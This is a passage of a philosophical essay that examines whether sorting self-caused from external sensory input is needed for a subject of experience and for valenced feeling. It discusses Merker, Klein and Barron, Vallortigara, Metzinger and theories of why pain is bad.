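Perhaps sorting produces a self only when it serves a whole body. Thompson writes that a nervous system connects sense organs with muscles and glands, and so holds the animal together as a single mobile unit. This unity resembles the body-self of Jékely and colleagues, and requiring it excludes headphones, which cancel sound in an earcup but have no body to coordinate. But an animal can sort without this kind of unity. The cricket processes the sound of its song and the wind from its wings through separate pathways, and neither pathway concerns the whole animal. A robot with many sensors and joints could have this unity, so a defender of this view would have to count the robot as a subject or name a further requirement.

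Thompson also requires that the system produce and maintain itself. He compares a missile guidance system with a bacterium that swims towards sugar. In both, sensing guides movement and movement changes what the system senses. The bacterium also keeps itself alive, so sugar matters to it as food. Thompson thinks the bacterium has a point of view, at least in a minimal sense, whereas an observer merely attributes one to the missile.

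This gives a principled reason to exclude headphones and missiles, but it relies mostly on self-maintenance. Christoff and colleagues connect self-maintenance to sorting by treating homeostatic regulation as another way of distinguishing self from non-self. Homeostasis does keep the body distinct from its surroundings, but a body can keep its temperature steady without registering whether its own activity or the weather caused a change. The meaning of "self" also shifts from the organism in homeostasis to the source of an action in sensorimotor sorting. Oaks regulate themselves too, so a defender must explain why self-maintenance makes some organisms subjects and not others.

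Thompson also accepts that this is only part of an account of subjectivity. A sensorimotor theory may explain how a red carpet becomes available to a person's attention and action, but he argues that this doesn't explain why the experience of seeing red is present to her as her own.

The remaining reply concerns point of view. *Phenomenal interface theory* (Klein and Barron, 2025) traces basic consciousness to the way mobile animals choose their actions, and it distinguishes two kinds of representation. A *de se* representation is about oneself as oneself. For example, a shopper may see on a security screen that somebody's bag is open, but she has a de se thought only when she realises that the bag is hers. A *de hinc* representation, a term taken from the philosopher Susanna Schellenberg, presents the world "from here". A bee could represent a flower as being ahead and to the left without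 having any thought about itself.

An animal can correct for its own movement without thinking about itself, which answers one form of the circularity objection. Sorting self-caused from outside input can also help create the animal's point of view. As an insect flies, nearby objects sweep across its eyes faster than distant ones, but it can use this difference to judge distance only if it allows for its own motion.

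A system can represent the world from its own position without being a subject. A robot vacuum cleaner may map a room relative to its own position and correct the map as it moves. Klein and Barron do not think such robots are conscious, because in their view consciousness depends on how a system does this, not only on whether it does. They also say that they begin by assuming that activity in certain structures is sufficient for consciousness. Their account describes what a simple subject's perspective might be like, but it doesn't show that sorting self-caused from outside input is enough to make a system a subject.

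Sorting therefore supports a practical self, meaning a body that a control system treats as the source of its movements and often also as the place from which it locates other things. In people, the same kind of prediction contributes to the sense of agency. A creature could have all of this and still have no experiences, and the evidence from schizophrenia and brain damage does not show that a subject of experience needs it. A defender of step 2 would have to argue that only a body of this kind could have experiences, whether or not sorting makes them possible.

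## Why do some theories trace consciousness to the problem of self-motion?

A moving animal has to do more than sort self-caused from outside input, which may not be enough to produce a subject. It also has to choose what to do next, which means relating the things around it to what its body can do and what it needs, while its own movements keep disturbing its senses. Some theories hold that brains solved this problem by forming a stable view of the world from the animal's position, and that an animal with such a view is conscious. If one of these theories is right, it could supply the reason step 2 lacks for thinking that only creatures that sense and move can have experiences.

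### A world that holds still

When a person looks around a room, the images on her retinas keep shifting, and many muscles work together to turn her eyes and head. She is aware of almost none of this, and sees a room that stays still. In *The liabilities of mobility*, Merker treats this contrast as a clue to what consciousness is for. Consciousness includes the stable world in which a person acts, but excludes the corrections that make it stable and most of her muscle movements. Merker concluded that the purpose of consciousness was to help animals make decisions.

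In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, Merker (2007) writes that an animal has to pick a target, pick an action and rank its needs, and that each choice depends on the others. He calls this the "selection triangle". For example, an animal may be slightly more thirsty than hungry. If it is standing beside a berry bush and the nearest pool is at the top of a steep slope, it may do better to eat first, but not if it is already halfway up the slope. Merker allows that a nervous system could make the three choices separately, but thinks it would choose better if each could directly influence the others.

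For that, the brain needs all the information in a common format, and even two senses can give different directions for the same object. Suppose the eyes are turned 20 degrees to the left in the head, and an object appears 10 degrees to the right of where they are pointing. The object is then 10 degrees to the left of the nose. If it makes a sound, the ears, which are fixed to the head, indicate 10 degrees left, while the retina indicates 10 degrees right. The brain can match the sight to the sound only if it allows for the position of the eyes, and it has to do so again each time they move.

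Merker proposes that the brain solves the whole problem with a kind of simulation, in which a model of the body sits inside a model of the world. The two share one coordinate system, and the model world stays still when the real body moves. The animal's needs then influence which target in the model it pursues. The origin of the coordinates is the *ego-centre*, which experiments on people have located inside the head, behind the bridge of the nose. Merker thinks a conscious subject occupies this position. Everything in the model has a direction from the ego-centre, but the ego-centre itself never appears among the things perceived. An animal could therefore have a first-person perspective without any picture of itself.

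Merker (2013) explains in *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self* why the model's origin should be in the head. Most actions begin with a shift of gaze, and the hand follows. Gaze shifts consist mainly of rotations of the eyes and head, so with the origin in the head, the angle at which a target appears is also the angle the gaze has to turn.

The theory also suggests why some bodily states feel bad. People breathe without noticing as long as the gases in their blood stay within normal limits. They feel overwhelming panic when the levels go outside those limits. Merker proposes that breathing becomes relevant to the choice of action only at that point, because the person may need to clear an obstruction or climb out of a pit full of carbon dioxide.

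Much of this structure could exist without experience. The software of a video game keeps track of a stable world, places a body in it and draws the scene from a viewpoint that never appears in the picture. It can also make a character look for food when its energy is low. Few people would say that the character sees anything or feels hungry. Merker can answer that the game lacks the specific neural arrangements on which he thinks consciousness depends. If he does, the resemblance between the model and experience can't support the theory by itself, and he needs evidence from brains.

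### Is the midbrain enough?

Merker places the original form of the model in the upper brainstem, around the *superior colliculus*, a layered structure in the roof of the midbrain. Its layers contain stacked maps of space from sight, hearing and touch. It connects with regions that regulate needs and emotions, and receives signals about actions from the basal ganglia. If this system is enough for consciousness, a creature without a cerebral cortex could be conscious.

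Some of the evidence comes from brain surgery. Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper, whose 1954 book drew on 750 operations for epilepsy, removed large areas of cortex from patients who were awake and talking to them. The patients remained conscious throughout. In absence seizures, by contrast, a person goes blank for a few seconds and often doesn't know afterwards that anything happened. Penfield and Jasper never produced the full electrical pattern of an absence seizure by stimulating the cortex, and suspected that the seizures began in the upper brainstem.

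Animals can also do a great deal without a cortex. Rats whose cortex has been removed still climb, groom, play and mate, and a casual observer would not notice anything wrong with them in an ordinary cage. Rats that lose the cortex soon after birth can later raise pups.

The human evidence comes mainly from children with *hydranencephaly*, a condition in which most of the cortex is missing from before birth. Alan Shewmon and colleagues examined four such children in 1999 and judged all of them conscious. Merker joined an internet group for parents and carers, read more than 26,000 messages, and spent a week with five of the families. The children smiled, laughed and cried in response to what happened around them, and they preferred some toys and tunes to others. Some kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or pressed switches to start a toy, and showed signs of pleasure when they did.

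The small pieces of cortex that often survive in these children are an unlikely explanation, because they are usually in visual areas and rarely in auditory ones, yet the children generally hear better than they see. In 1926 the neurologist Eduard Gamper described a girl who could smile although her thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, did not function and she had no brain tissue above it.

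Several commentaries published with Merker's article questioned what these behaviours show. *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?* (2007) accepts that the midbrain is crucial for being awake, but holds that phenomenal consciousness seems to need the cortex and thalamus. Doesburg and Ward (2007) thought Merker's behavioural signs of consciousness were vague and led to contradictory verdicts. Collerton and Perry (2007) objected that his definition would count almost every organism with a brain as conscious. Edelman (2007) agreed that function matters more than having a cortex, but thought consciousness appeared with complex interactions like those between the thalamus and cortex.

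Blindsight is one reason the critics doubt that the midbrain is enough for consciousness. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can respond correctly to things they say they can't see. Their midbrain still receives signals from the eyes, but apparently without any visual experience. A possible reply, based on Merker's evidence, is that damage to the cortex can also disrupt the midbrain. When surgeons remove the visual areas on one side of a cat's brain, the cat stops responding to anything on the opposite side. If they then remove the superior colliculus on the undamaged side, the cat can turn towards moving things again. So the midbrain could have guided the cat all along, but the first operation had upset the balance between the midbrain's two sides. However, the cat recovers only the ability to locate and approach things, which people with blindsight may also have.

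The children's absence seizures are a better answer to the suggestion that the children are merely awake. Parents notice when a child has "gone" and when she is back, and Merker argues that a child couldn't lose consciousness in this way if she had none to lose. But parents can observe only a loss of responsiveness, and someone who thinks the children respond without experiencing anything could accept that the seizures interrupt their responses.

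Even if the children are conscious, a stabilised model of the world may not be the reason. The upper brainstem also controls wakefulness and produces emotional reactions, and the children show pleasure and distress more clearly than anything else. Many of them see poorly and all have severe difficulty moving, so they may make little use of the parts of Merker's model that correct for self-motion.

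Merker later gave the thalamus a larger role. He suggests that a brain with a cortex may form its final estimate of its surroundings in the *pulvinar*, a part of the thalamus that combines signals from many cortical areas and the superior colliculus. He also calculated that such small structures have enough room for this estimate. About 164,000 picture elements can represent everything one eye sees, in black and white, at full sharpness, and he estimates that a few million neurons could cover all the senses. This answers the worry that the structures are too small, but it doesn't show that they form the estimate, because many regions have a few million neurons.

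### From midbrain to insects

In 2016 Andrew Barron and Colin Klein extended Merker's theory to insects. Birch sets out their argument in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*. The superior colliculus and the insect brain's central complex both combine several senses to model the moving animal in its surroundings, and send the result to motor systems. Barron and Klein argued that if such a system is enough for consciousness in vertebrates, the equivalent system should be enough in insects.

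Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, objects that this takes two unsettled claims for granted: that scientists have found which part of the human brain produces consciousness, and that anything functionally similar must also be conscious. He does not deny that insects are conscious, and the theory he helped develop gives reason to expect that they are, but he argues that nobody can check the inference. In people, researchers can find out whether a kind of brain activity accompanies experience by asking them what they experienced, but they can't ask an insect.

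Merker himself had contrasted insects with vertebrates. An ant can survive for a time without its brain and can still perform many complex actions if something stimulates its body. This suggests that its brain is less of a central controller than a vertebrate's. But a brainless ant does not relate its actions to anything at a distance, an ability that Barron and Klein attribute to the central complex and its connections. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* puts the general idea more cautiously, suggesting that consciousness may have evolved as a consequence of building a unified simulation of the organism in its environment.

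### A bee with several things to want

Klein and Barron now put the argument in a more general form, phenomenal interface theory, which does not depend on comparing two brain regions. They start with a foraging bee, who has to choose between nectar and pollen, avoid predators and get home before she runs out of energy. Each action changes which actions are possible next, and the food benefits the colony only once she brings it back.

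To choose well, the bee's brain needs to estimate the value of each possible action. In the theory of learning by reward, a *Q-value* is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given situation. Klein and Barron think that a bee needs a vector of Q-values for each action, with separate entries for different kinds of reward, and that she can't always reduce the vector to one number with a fixed weighted sum.

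An invented example shows why. Suppose that a bee can visit one of three patches of flowers, and that (nectar, pollen) stands for what she expects to bring home:

- clover: (8, 1)
- poppies: (1, 8)
- a mixed patch: (4, 4)

If nectar has weight w and pollen has weight 1 − w, the clover scores 1 + 7w, the poppies 8 − 7w and the mixed patch 4. The clover and poppy scores always average 4.5, so at least one of them beats the mixed patch whatever the weights are. But if the colony urgently needs at least 3 units each of nectar and pollen, only the mixed patch provides enough of both. A bee that adds up the rewards with fixed weights would never choose that patch, but one that keeps the two values separate can.

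The *phenomenal interface* is the system that produces these vectors. It first has to correct for the bee's own motion, since wind and flight both shift what she sees. It then has to combine, in a common frame, information from her different senses, the state of her body and what she has learned about the value of things. Choosing an action comes later, and different animals might do it in different ways. Klein and Barron think the frame can take any form that lets the brain work out the values, whereas Merker thinks it has to be a map.

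Klein and Barron argue that an animal with such an interface has a first-person perspective. If a flower drifts to the left across a bee's eyes, she can bring it back by turning left. She can also combine several turns, or undo one with another. They cite Henri Poincaré's argument that operations with this structure are enough to define a space with an origin, which in this case is the bee. Insects can also keep track of their heading for a while after losing sight of a landmark, so they don't have to work out their direction again from each new image.

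The interface also makes the value of things depend on the animal's state. In fruit flies, signals from the body alter the output of the *mushroom bodies*, a pair of brain structures involved in learning, so that smells associated with food attract a fly only when it is hungry. Klein and Barron describe this as subjective value. But a smell could draw a hungry fly towards food without feeling good.

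To get from this to experience, they rely on their starting assumption that certain structures are sufficient for consciousness. They treat the similarities between the interface and conscious experience as evidence that they have described the right process, but don't try to show from first principles why that process should involve any experience. They compare themselves to Thomas Hunt Morgan, who used the positions of genes on chromosomes to explain why some genes tend to be inherited together, before anyone knew how chromosomes carry hereditary information.

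The comparison is a fair defence of working with an unproven assumption. But Morgan could check his explanation independently by recording which traits his flies' offspring inherited, whereas Klein and Barron have no independent record of which insects had experiences. If the assumption were wrong, the interface could still explain everything they say about how bees forage.

They exclude robots by requiring that a system work in the right way. This requirement is hard to apply because, as they admit, the function an interface computes is "as yet unknown". Their description has to be general enough to cover both blind people and insects, which have very different inputs and circuits, but making it more general also makes it harder to exclude a machine. They leave open whether any existing machine qualifies.

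### A finger that touches and a finger that is touched

Vallortigara begins with what happens at the surface of an animal's body, whereas Merker, like Klein and Barron, begins with the animal's view of its surroundings. Vallortigara adopts the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid's idea that the senses provide both sensations and perceptions. When someone smells a rose, the sweet smell is a sensation and her awareness of the rose is a perception. He also adopts the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's idea that a sensation is the body's active response to what is happening to it.

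His model compares two motor signals, a copy of the body's local reaction and a copy of the command for a larger movement. The sensory signal gets through in either case, but the person feels it only if the copy of the local reaction survives the comparison.

He illustrates this with a finger and a small pyramid. Suppose each copy has a strength of 1. If the pyramid moves and hits a resting finger, there is no arm command to cancel the copy of the local reaction. The remainder is 1, so the person feels something happening to her finger. If she moves her arm until her finger meets the pyramid, the two copies cancel and the remainder is 0. She then perceives an external object without any sensation in the finger.

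Taken literally, this means that people feel nothing when they touch things, but someone who runs a finger along sandpaper feels its roughness, and someone who presses on a thorn feels pain. Vallortigara's own description is milder. He says that in active touch it is "quite difficult" to focus on the feeling in the finger, and a feeling that is hard to attend to can still be there. In the force-matching experiments, people felt self-produced touch more weakly, but they still felt it. These experiments don't test his example directly, because people pressed on a resting finger with the other hand, but they don't suggest that an action removes sensation altogether.

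He could say that the cancellation is only partial. If a thorn sets off a local reaction of strength 3, an arm command of strength 1 leaves 2, which the person would feel as pain. But the arm command may be the same whether the finger is about to touch a thorn, a cushion or nothing. If it touches nothing, the remainder is 0 − 1 = −1, and it is unclear what the person should feel. The brain could avoid this problem by predicting the local reaction from the command and what it knows about the object. The theory would then imply that people feel only the touches they did not predict. Yet a person who presses her own bruise feels pain even though she expects it.

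Vallortigara extends the theory to vision by pointing out that people feel nothing during saccades, the rapid eye movements that shift the gaze. But his theory predicts that people should still perceive objects when their own movement cancels the sensation, and they hardly seem to see objects during a saccade. He also cites blindsight as a case of perception without sensation, but active touch is very different. Someone who feels for her keys in a bag can say without guessing that they are cold and hard, whereas people with blindsight often need persuading to guess what is in front of them.

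Pandit describes a related idea in a paper on anaesthesia. When feedback from a movement matches the command, the cortex does not need to be aware of what happened, and a mismatch rouses it to send a correction. This would explain why people notice little of what they do automatically. Unlike in Vallortigara's theory, a match would make perception unnecessary too.

Vallortigara's complaint that earlier accounts don't explain feeling also applies to his own. In his theory, the copy gives the sensory signal a "sense of authorship", marking it as something the body is doing. That may help explain why a sensation seems to belong to the person who has it, but it doesn't explain why a signal with this sense of authorship feels like anything.

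Vallortigara thinks that animals with efference copies should be phenomenally conscious, and that the minimum circuit for a sensation is a sensory neuron, a motor neuron and an interneuron. The efference copies that biologists have traced don't establish this. The cricket's interneuron, for example, carries a copy of the command to sing, not of a reaction to being touched. Vallortigara also thinks that in animals like humans, the reaction moved inside the brain over evolution, which is how he explains why people who can't move still feel. This makes the theory harder to test, because researchers would have to identify the reaction without seeing any movement.

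### Having a point of view

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, one of the researchers behind the idea of the body-self, makes a less specific claim. Vallortigara lists him with Merker among those who connect efference copies with the origins of consciousness. In his book *Metazoa* (2020), Godfrey-Smith treats subjectivity as the point of view of an animal that senses and acts as a unit. As animals evolved, the world came to appear to some of them from a particular place, and they could change it by acting. He thinks this makes the existence of subjects less mysterious, since a subject need not be anything more than such an animal.

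He doesn't claim that this fully explains experience. He thinks subjectivity developed gradually, so there may have been no first animal that had it. He also thinks the large-scale patterns of electrical activity in brains probably matter, so a machine with the same links between sensing and acting might lack something that animals have. This makes his account less vulnerable to counterexamples like noise-cancelling headphones, but it also makes the sensorimotor loop only part of the explanation.

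| Theory | What an animal needs | Is that enough for consciousness? |
|---|---|---|
| Merker | A stable model that joins world, body and needs | Yes, in the right neural arrangement |
| Klein and Barron | A common frame for sensing, bodily state and value | Yes, by assumption |
| Vallortigara | A copy of the body's reaction, compared with other motor commands | Apparently yes |
| Godfrey-Smith | A point of view, from sensing and acting as a unit | Not by itself |

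None of these theories treats movement as enough for consciousness. Merker gives a jellyfish that hunts and steers as an example of an animal without experience. Distinguishing self-caused input from outside input isn't enough either for Merker or for Klein and Barron, whose theories also require needs or values in the same system.

Klein and Barron say less about whether sorting self-caused sensory changes from external ones is necessary. They point out that an animal with image-forming eyes has a strong need to correct for its own motion, whereas one that follows a chemical trail may need very little correction. The trail-following animal could still have several needs to weigh against one another. If it weighed them in a common frame, it might meet the main requirement of their theory while doing little sorting. To rule this out, Klein and Barron would have to show that a common frame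 is impossible without correction for self-motion.

### How something began and what it needs now

Even if consciousness evolved because moving animals needed a stable view of the world, a conscious animal might not have to keep moving. Two of the small bones in the human middle ear evolved from the jaw bones of our distant ancestors, but hearing doesn't require moving the jaw. Natural selection explains why a structure spread, but we have to study how the structure works to learn what it depends on now.

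In most of these theories, the structure doesn't depend on movement from moment to moment. A model that keeps the perceived world stable while an animal moves persists when the animal stands still, and an insect's sense of its heading can persist after its landmark is out of sight. Merker's case relies partly on children who can barely move. Vallortigara's theory is the most demanding, since each sensation requires a comparison of motor signals, but he allows these signals to be entirely internal.

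It is also uncertain what natural selection favoured. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, point out that selection acts only on the outward effects of what happens in a mind. If consciousness evolved for a purpose, an animal without it should be worse at something, and researchers should be able to test which species can do that thing. But success would be evidence of consciousness only if unconscious processes could not do equally well, and even a cheap video camera can keep a picture steady while it moves. Perhaps selection favoured good decisions, and consciousness was a by-product of the system that made them.

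Comparing species can't easily settle this either. The mobile animals that people most readily regard as conscious also have centralised brains, memory and the ability to learn, so any of these might be what matters.

Klein and Barron's theory gives more support to the idea that an animal has to move at some point in its life. They think an interface learns most of the details of a particular animal's body, needs and abilities. A bee that had never moved might have no way to learn how her turns change what she sees. But once the interface had formed, its common frame could remain in use when she stopped moving, and she might have inherited a rough version of it.

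## Must pleasure and pain be good or bad for a self?

Even if consciousness did arise in animals that sense and move, the argument would still need an explanation of why a feeling can be good or bad only for a creature that sorts its inputs by cause. Steps 3 and 4 have to provide it. According to step 3, valenced experience must be good or bad for a subject, and according to step 4, that subject is the minimal self of step 2.

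People often support step 3 by saying that a pain has to be somebody's pain. This could mean any of three things:

- Every pain has a bearer, which is whoever or whatever is in pain.
- Every pain is bad for someone.
- Every pain represents its bearer as a self, so that feeling it includes being aware of oneself as the one in pain.

A pain could have a bearer without representing one, just as a sneeze comes from someone but doesn't represent them. Something can also be bad for an individual without representing that individual. Blight is bad for an oak, although nothing in the blight or the oak represents the oak. Similarly, a burn could make an animal's life worse even if the animal experienced only an awful heat on the skin.

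Sneezes and blight aren't experiences, so someone could object that *felt* badness is different because it has to feel bad for oneself. This is an extra claim about experience, which doesn't follow from the fact that a pain has a bearer and is bad for that bearer. The claim may be true, but it wouldn't establish step 4, because an animal might, for example, represent itself as a body in a certain place without working out which of its sensations it had caused.

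### When is a pain bad?

Some pains don't seem bad for the people who have them. *Why is Pain Bad?* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, cites very spicy food and deep massage, which people can enjoy although they hurt. This is a problem for the view that pain is bad simply because of how it feels. It also seems inadequate to say that a pain is bad just because the person dislikes it. A toddler may dislike her mother's kiss on a whim, and this hardly makes the kiss bad for her.

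The philosopher Gwen Bradford combines the two ideas. In her view, a painful experience is bad because it feels unpleasant, unless the person has an attitude towards it that cancels the badness. The attitude can only remove badness, so an unpleasant pain is bad even if the person has no attitude towards it. A creature that couldn't reflect on its experiences would therefore be unable to cancel the badness of its pain.

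*Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?* describes a case that isolates the badness of the pain itself. A torturer hurts someone's tooth for two minutes but promises to stop after that, repair the tooth and erase the memory. The victim is tough and feels no fear. The pain does no lasting harm, yet it still seems bad to undergo. The case supports the claim that unpleasant pain is bad for its bearer. It does not support the claim that the victim must represent herself as harmed or threatened, because she knows she will be fine.

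### Pain that one cannot disown

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger gives the most explicit argument that suffering requires a represented self. Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, sets out four conditions:

- *Consciousness.* People in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia do not suffer.
- *A phenomenal self-model*, which is a system's conscious representation of itself as a whole. It makes the suffering feel like the system's own.
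- *Negative valence.* A state with negative value becomes part of the self-model. The system doesn't need to understand its own preferences, as long as it wants the experience to end.
- *Transparency.* The system cannot experience its representations as representations, so the awfulness of a pain seems simply real.

He holds that all four are necessary, but does not claim they are enough. His argument relies mainly on the second and fourth. In his view, to suffer is to be forced to identify with a bad state and unable to get any distance from it. The person wants the state to end, but experiences it as a state of herself. Pain also takes over her attention, so she loses some control over her mind.

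In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) considers a machine that could recognise its self-model as a model. It would have what he calls a system model, and could consciously represent its frustrated wishes without identifying with them. He thinks such a machine would not suffer. He also predicts that people would lose the experience of selfhood if they could recognise their whole self-model as a model.

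These are conditions for suffering, but sentience requires only that some experience feels good or bad. Metzinger distinguishes the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness, and pain from suffering. Someone could accept all four conditions and still think that a creature with no self-model could feel something unpleasant without suffering.

In the 2021 paper he rules this out by saying that removing any of the conditions would prevent negative experience. But he defines negative experience as any conscious experience that a system would avoid if it had a choice. An animal could avoid an experience without thinking of it as its own, so the definition doesn't explain why a self-model is necessary.

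A further problem is that Metzinger's argument about distance may not extend to pleasure. It concerns someone trapped in a state she wants to leave, and he points out that happiness usually lacks this urgent wish for change. Someone enjoying a warm bath, for example, isn't trying to get out. So even if the argument succeeds for suffering, a creature without a self-model might still feel pleasure, and would then be sentient.

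Metzinger's self-model also differs from the self in step 2, and he does not require a self-model for consciousness. *Precis of Being No One* describes the simplest conscious experience as the presence of a world. It traces the sense that an experience is "mine" to a body's representation of itself as located in space and time. A system could represent its location without separating the input it causes from the input it doesn't. A defender of the sensorimotor argument would therefore have to show that self-location depends on this sorting before using Metzinger's conclusion.

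Since nobody knows exactly what suffering requires, Metzinger thinks people should be cautious and treat any system with a self-model, however rudimentary, as morally significant. By the same reasoning, if there is a fair chance that his second condition is wrong, people should extend this caution to conscious systems that have no self-model.

### Suffering without an owner

Several philosophers have denied that there is a self and still taken suffering seriously. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume reported that when he looked inward he found only particular perceptions, such as heat, cold, pain and pleasure, and never a self that had them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that a person's existence consists in a body, a brain and a series of connected physical and mental events. He thought one could describe all of these, including the pains, without mentioning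 a person who had them.

The Buddhist philosopher Śāntideva, who wrote in about the eighth century, compared a person to a queue or an army, which is nothing apart from its members. He concluded that suffering has no owner, and that we should prevent it anyway because it is suffering.

These arguments are aimed at a self that exists in addition to the body and its experiences, but a bearer of pain doesn't have to be separate from them. A queue can be long although it is nothing more than the people in it, and a living body or a stream of experiences could be in pain in the same sense. Such a bearer also satisfies the logician Gottlob Frege's intuition that it is absurd for a pain to wander about the world without anyone having it.

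The claim that every pain is bad *for someone* is harder to reconcile with Śāntideva's argument. If suffering is bad but has no owner, then it isn't bad for anyone, and step 3 is false as stated. A defender can reply that "someone" may refer to the stream of experiences, but this saves step 3 only by making it a much weaker claim.

None of this shows that anyone can suffer without a *sense* of self. Hume and Parfit presumably felt like selves as much as other people do. Metzinger also denies that selves exist, but he accepts that people have the experience of being one, and he thinks suffering requires that experience. He mentions that Buddhist philosophers have investigated for 25 centuries whether the end of self-consciousness would end suffering.

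An early Buddhist discourse suggests a less sweeping answer. It compares bodily pain to an arrow. An untrained person is also hit by a second arrow, her distress about the pain, whereas a trained person feels only the first, which still hurts. On this picture, identifying with a pain makes it worse, but part of the unpleasantness is there without identification. The discourse is a teaching and not an experiment, so it is useful here for showing how someone could deny Metzinger's second condition without denying that the sense of self matters.

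### Reports and commands

Another argument for a demanding self starts from what unpleasant pain seems to be about. According to *evaluativism*, an unpleasant pain is an experience that represents a condition of the body as bad for the subject. When someone burns her hand, she feels both a change in the hand and its being bad for her. Brian Cutter and Michael Tye (2011) and David Bain (2013) defended views of this kind.

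The words "for the subject" seem to imply that every unpleasant pain represents a self. Whether it does depends on how an experience represents anything. Cutter and Tye hold that experiences represent the features they track, much as a thermometer reading tracks temperature. On their view, an unpleasant pain represents damage as bad for the animal because the relevant brain state responds to conditions that are apt to harm the animal.

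This requires very little of the animal. A car's fuel gauge responds to the fuel left in that particular car, but it contains no representation of the car. The gauge's connection to the tank determines which car the reading concerns. An animal's nerves could determine whose body a pain concerns in the same way.

In Bennett Helm's more demanding version, a person feels pain against a background of concern for her own safety and integrity. Bain has suggested that people with pain asymbolia, who say they feel pain but don't seem to mind it, might be unable to experience bodily states as bad for themselves. If an animal needs this concern for itself before anything can hurt, unpleasant pain may require a sense of self after all. But concern for staying safe and whole is different from knowing what one has caused.

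The torturer case is a problem for every version of evaluativism. If unpleasant pain is a report that the body is in a bad condition, it is unclear why *having the report* should be bad, especially when somebody is about to repair the damage. Taking a painkiller seems sensible, even though it would remove the report and leave the injury untouched.

Bain (2017), in *Why Take Painkillers?*, accepts that the unpleasantness of pain is bad in itself and offers two explanations. The first appeals to people's desires not to have unpleasant experiences, so part of the badness lies in how a person regards her experience. The second appeals to pain being a kind of perception and not merely a judgement that something is wrong, so part of the badness lies in how the experience presents the body. He adds that rival theories based on desire cannot account for the badness either. He does not mention in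 either explanation whether the person knows what caused her experience.

*Imperative* theories treat pain as a command instead of a report. The best-known defenders include Manolo Martínez and Colin Klein, who also helped develop phenomenal interface theory. The pain of a sprained ankle is roughly the command "Keep your weight off this ankle!" A command can't be true or false, but one can obey or disobey it.

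A command need not describe the one who receives it, as when someone shouts "Stop!" at another person. The ankle command must pick out an ankle, but the body's wiring can do that, since the signal comes from one ankle and affects the muscles of the same body. If pain is a command of this kind, it can protect a body without representing a self.

However, it isn't clear that a command must feel bad. A red traffic light is a command to stop, but it rarely causes drivers distress. Unpleasant pain also seems to be a good reason to do something about it, while a mere order is not always a reason to obey.

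One response is that the command is about an experience, so unpleasantness means something like "Less of this!" and pleasure "More of this!" When a person meets a grizzly bear, "this" might refer to the sight of the approaching bear or to the fear itself. Either way, it refers to an experience, not a self. Only someone who has the experience could refer to it this way, so the experience must have a subject, but the subject needn't appear in the message.

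### What can be bad for a bacterium

Thompson's enactive approach explains how anything can be good or bad for an organism. It builds on his point that sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium keeps itself alive. A living cell produces the membrane and chemical reactions that sustain it, and it adjusts itself to avoid conditions that would destroy it. Whatever helps the cell keep itself alive is good for it.

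*Could All Life Be Sentient?* (Thompson, 2022) examines whether organisms that respond to such values must also *feel* them. One might argue that they must. A bacterium responds to some things as good and to others as bad, so the good things attract it and the bad ones repel it. On this argument, anything that is attracted or repelled has a motive, and motives come with pleasant or unpleasant feelings.

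Thompson thinks the last part is the weak point. He sees no contradiction in an organism that responds to what is good or bad for it but feels nothing, and feeling seems unnecessary to explain how bacteria behave. He has the same doubt about reafference. Even if a bacterium could sense the effects of its own movements as its own, and so had a sensorimotor self, this might show that it was an agent without showing that it felt anything. He doesn't conclude that bacteria feel nothing, and he also finds the arguments for restricting sentience to animals inconclusive.

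His account therefore explains for whom things are good or bad in terms of something older and simpler than any sorting of inputs. It supports the claim that things can be bad for an organism, but does not establish that they feel bad to it.

Thompson also describes the idea that an organism may feel its surroundings as good or bad through changes in a basic *feeling of being alive*. If so, an animal that felt something unpleasant would always be feeling itself as well, which would be a weak kind of self-awareness. This is close to the claim that every pain represents its bearer, although the feeling would involve no concepts. But the feeling would come from the processes that keep the animal alive, so the animal could have it while lying still, with no reafference to sort.

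### Deriving a self from valence

In *Why is anything conscious?*, Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) try to derive both objects and selves from valence. They use the word in a broader sense than the one used here, to mean whatever attracts or repels a living system, whether or not the system feels it.

Their formal model starts with a finite list of conditions that a body can bring about. Any combination of them that can hold at the same time is a *statement*. A *policy* is a statement that guides behaviour by limiting which further statements the body can express. Its *weakness* is the number of fuller statements that remain compatible with it, so a weaker policy leaves the body more options. Michael Timothy Bennett had earlier argued that a learner adapts fastest if it chooses the weakest policy that fits its experience.

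They then divide the possible ways of continuing into those in which the organism remains viable and those in which it doesn't. If V is the number of viable continuations and n is the number of them that a policy leaves open, the cost of the policy in bits is

F = log₂V − log₂n

As an invented example, suppose there are 8 viable continuations. A policy that leaves all 8 open loses nothing. If the learner is born with the fixed category "red things are food", and this rules out 4 of the 8, the loss is log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 3 − 2 = 1 bit. They prove that the loss rises whenever a built-in commitment that viability doesn't force excludes a viable continuation. They conclude that the best learner starts with only a signal of good or bad, and later builds neutral categories such as "red" out of it.

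The mathematics is simple, since removing options from a finite set leaves fewer of them. The conclusion about learning depends on the assumption that keeping viable options open is the right measure of success. An inborn category may be worth the options it removes if it saves an animal from learning by fatal mistakes. Bennett and colleagues allow that fixed behaviour may be more efficient in very predictable environments. The theorem is about viability, not pleasantness, so it doesn't show that feelings came before representations.

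The model introduces selves through the difference between observing and acting. Suppose Bob has only ever seen Alice wear a raincoat when it rains. If he wants rain and thinks the coat causes it, he may force Alice to put one on. To avoid this mistake, he needs to distinguish a coat he made her wear from one she chose to wear. The animal in the regression example makes the same mistake when it takes its own reactions for the effects of its actions.

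In the model, a description of an action contains everything in the matching description of an observation, plus additional information. Any part of that information that identifies who acted is a *causal identity*. An organism's *first-order self* is the weakest causal identity that marks its own actions as its own, and Bennett and colleagues equate it with reafference. An organism will develop one only if its body is complex enough to register the difference and its survival depends on doing so. A *second-order self* adds a model of how others see the organism, which a raven may use when it pretends to hide food in one place and then hides it somewhere else. A *third-order self* adds a story that continues over time.

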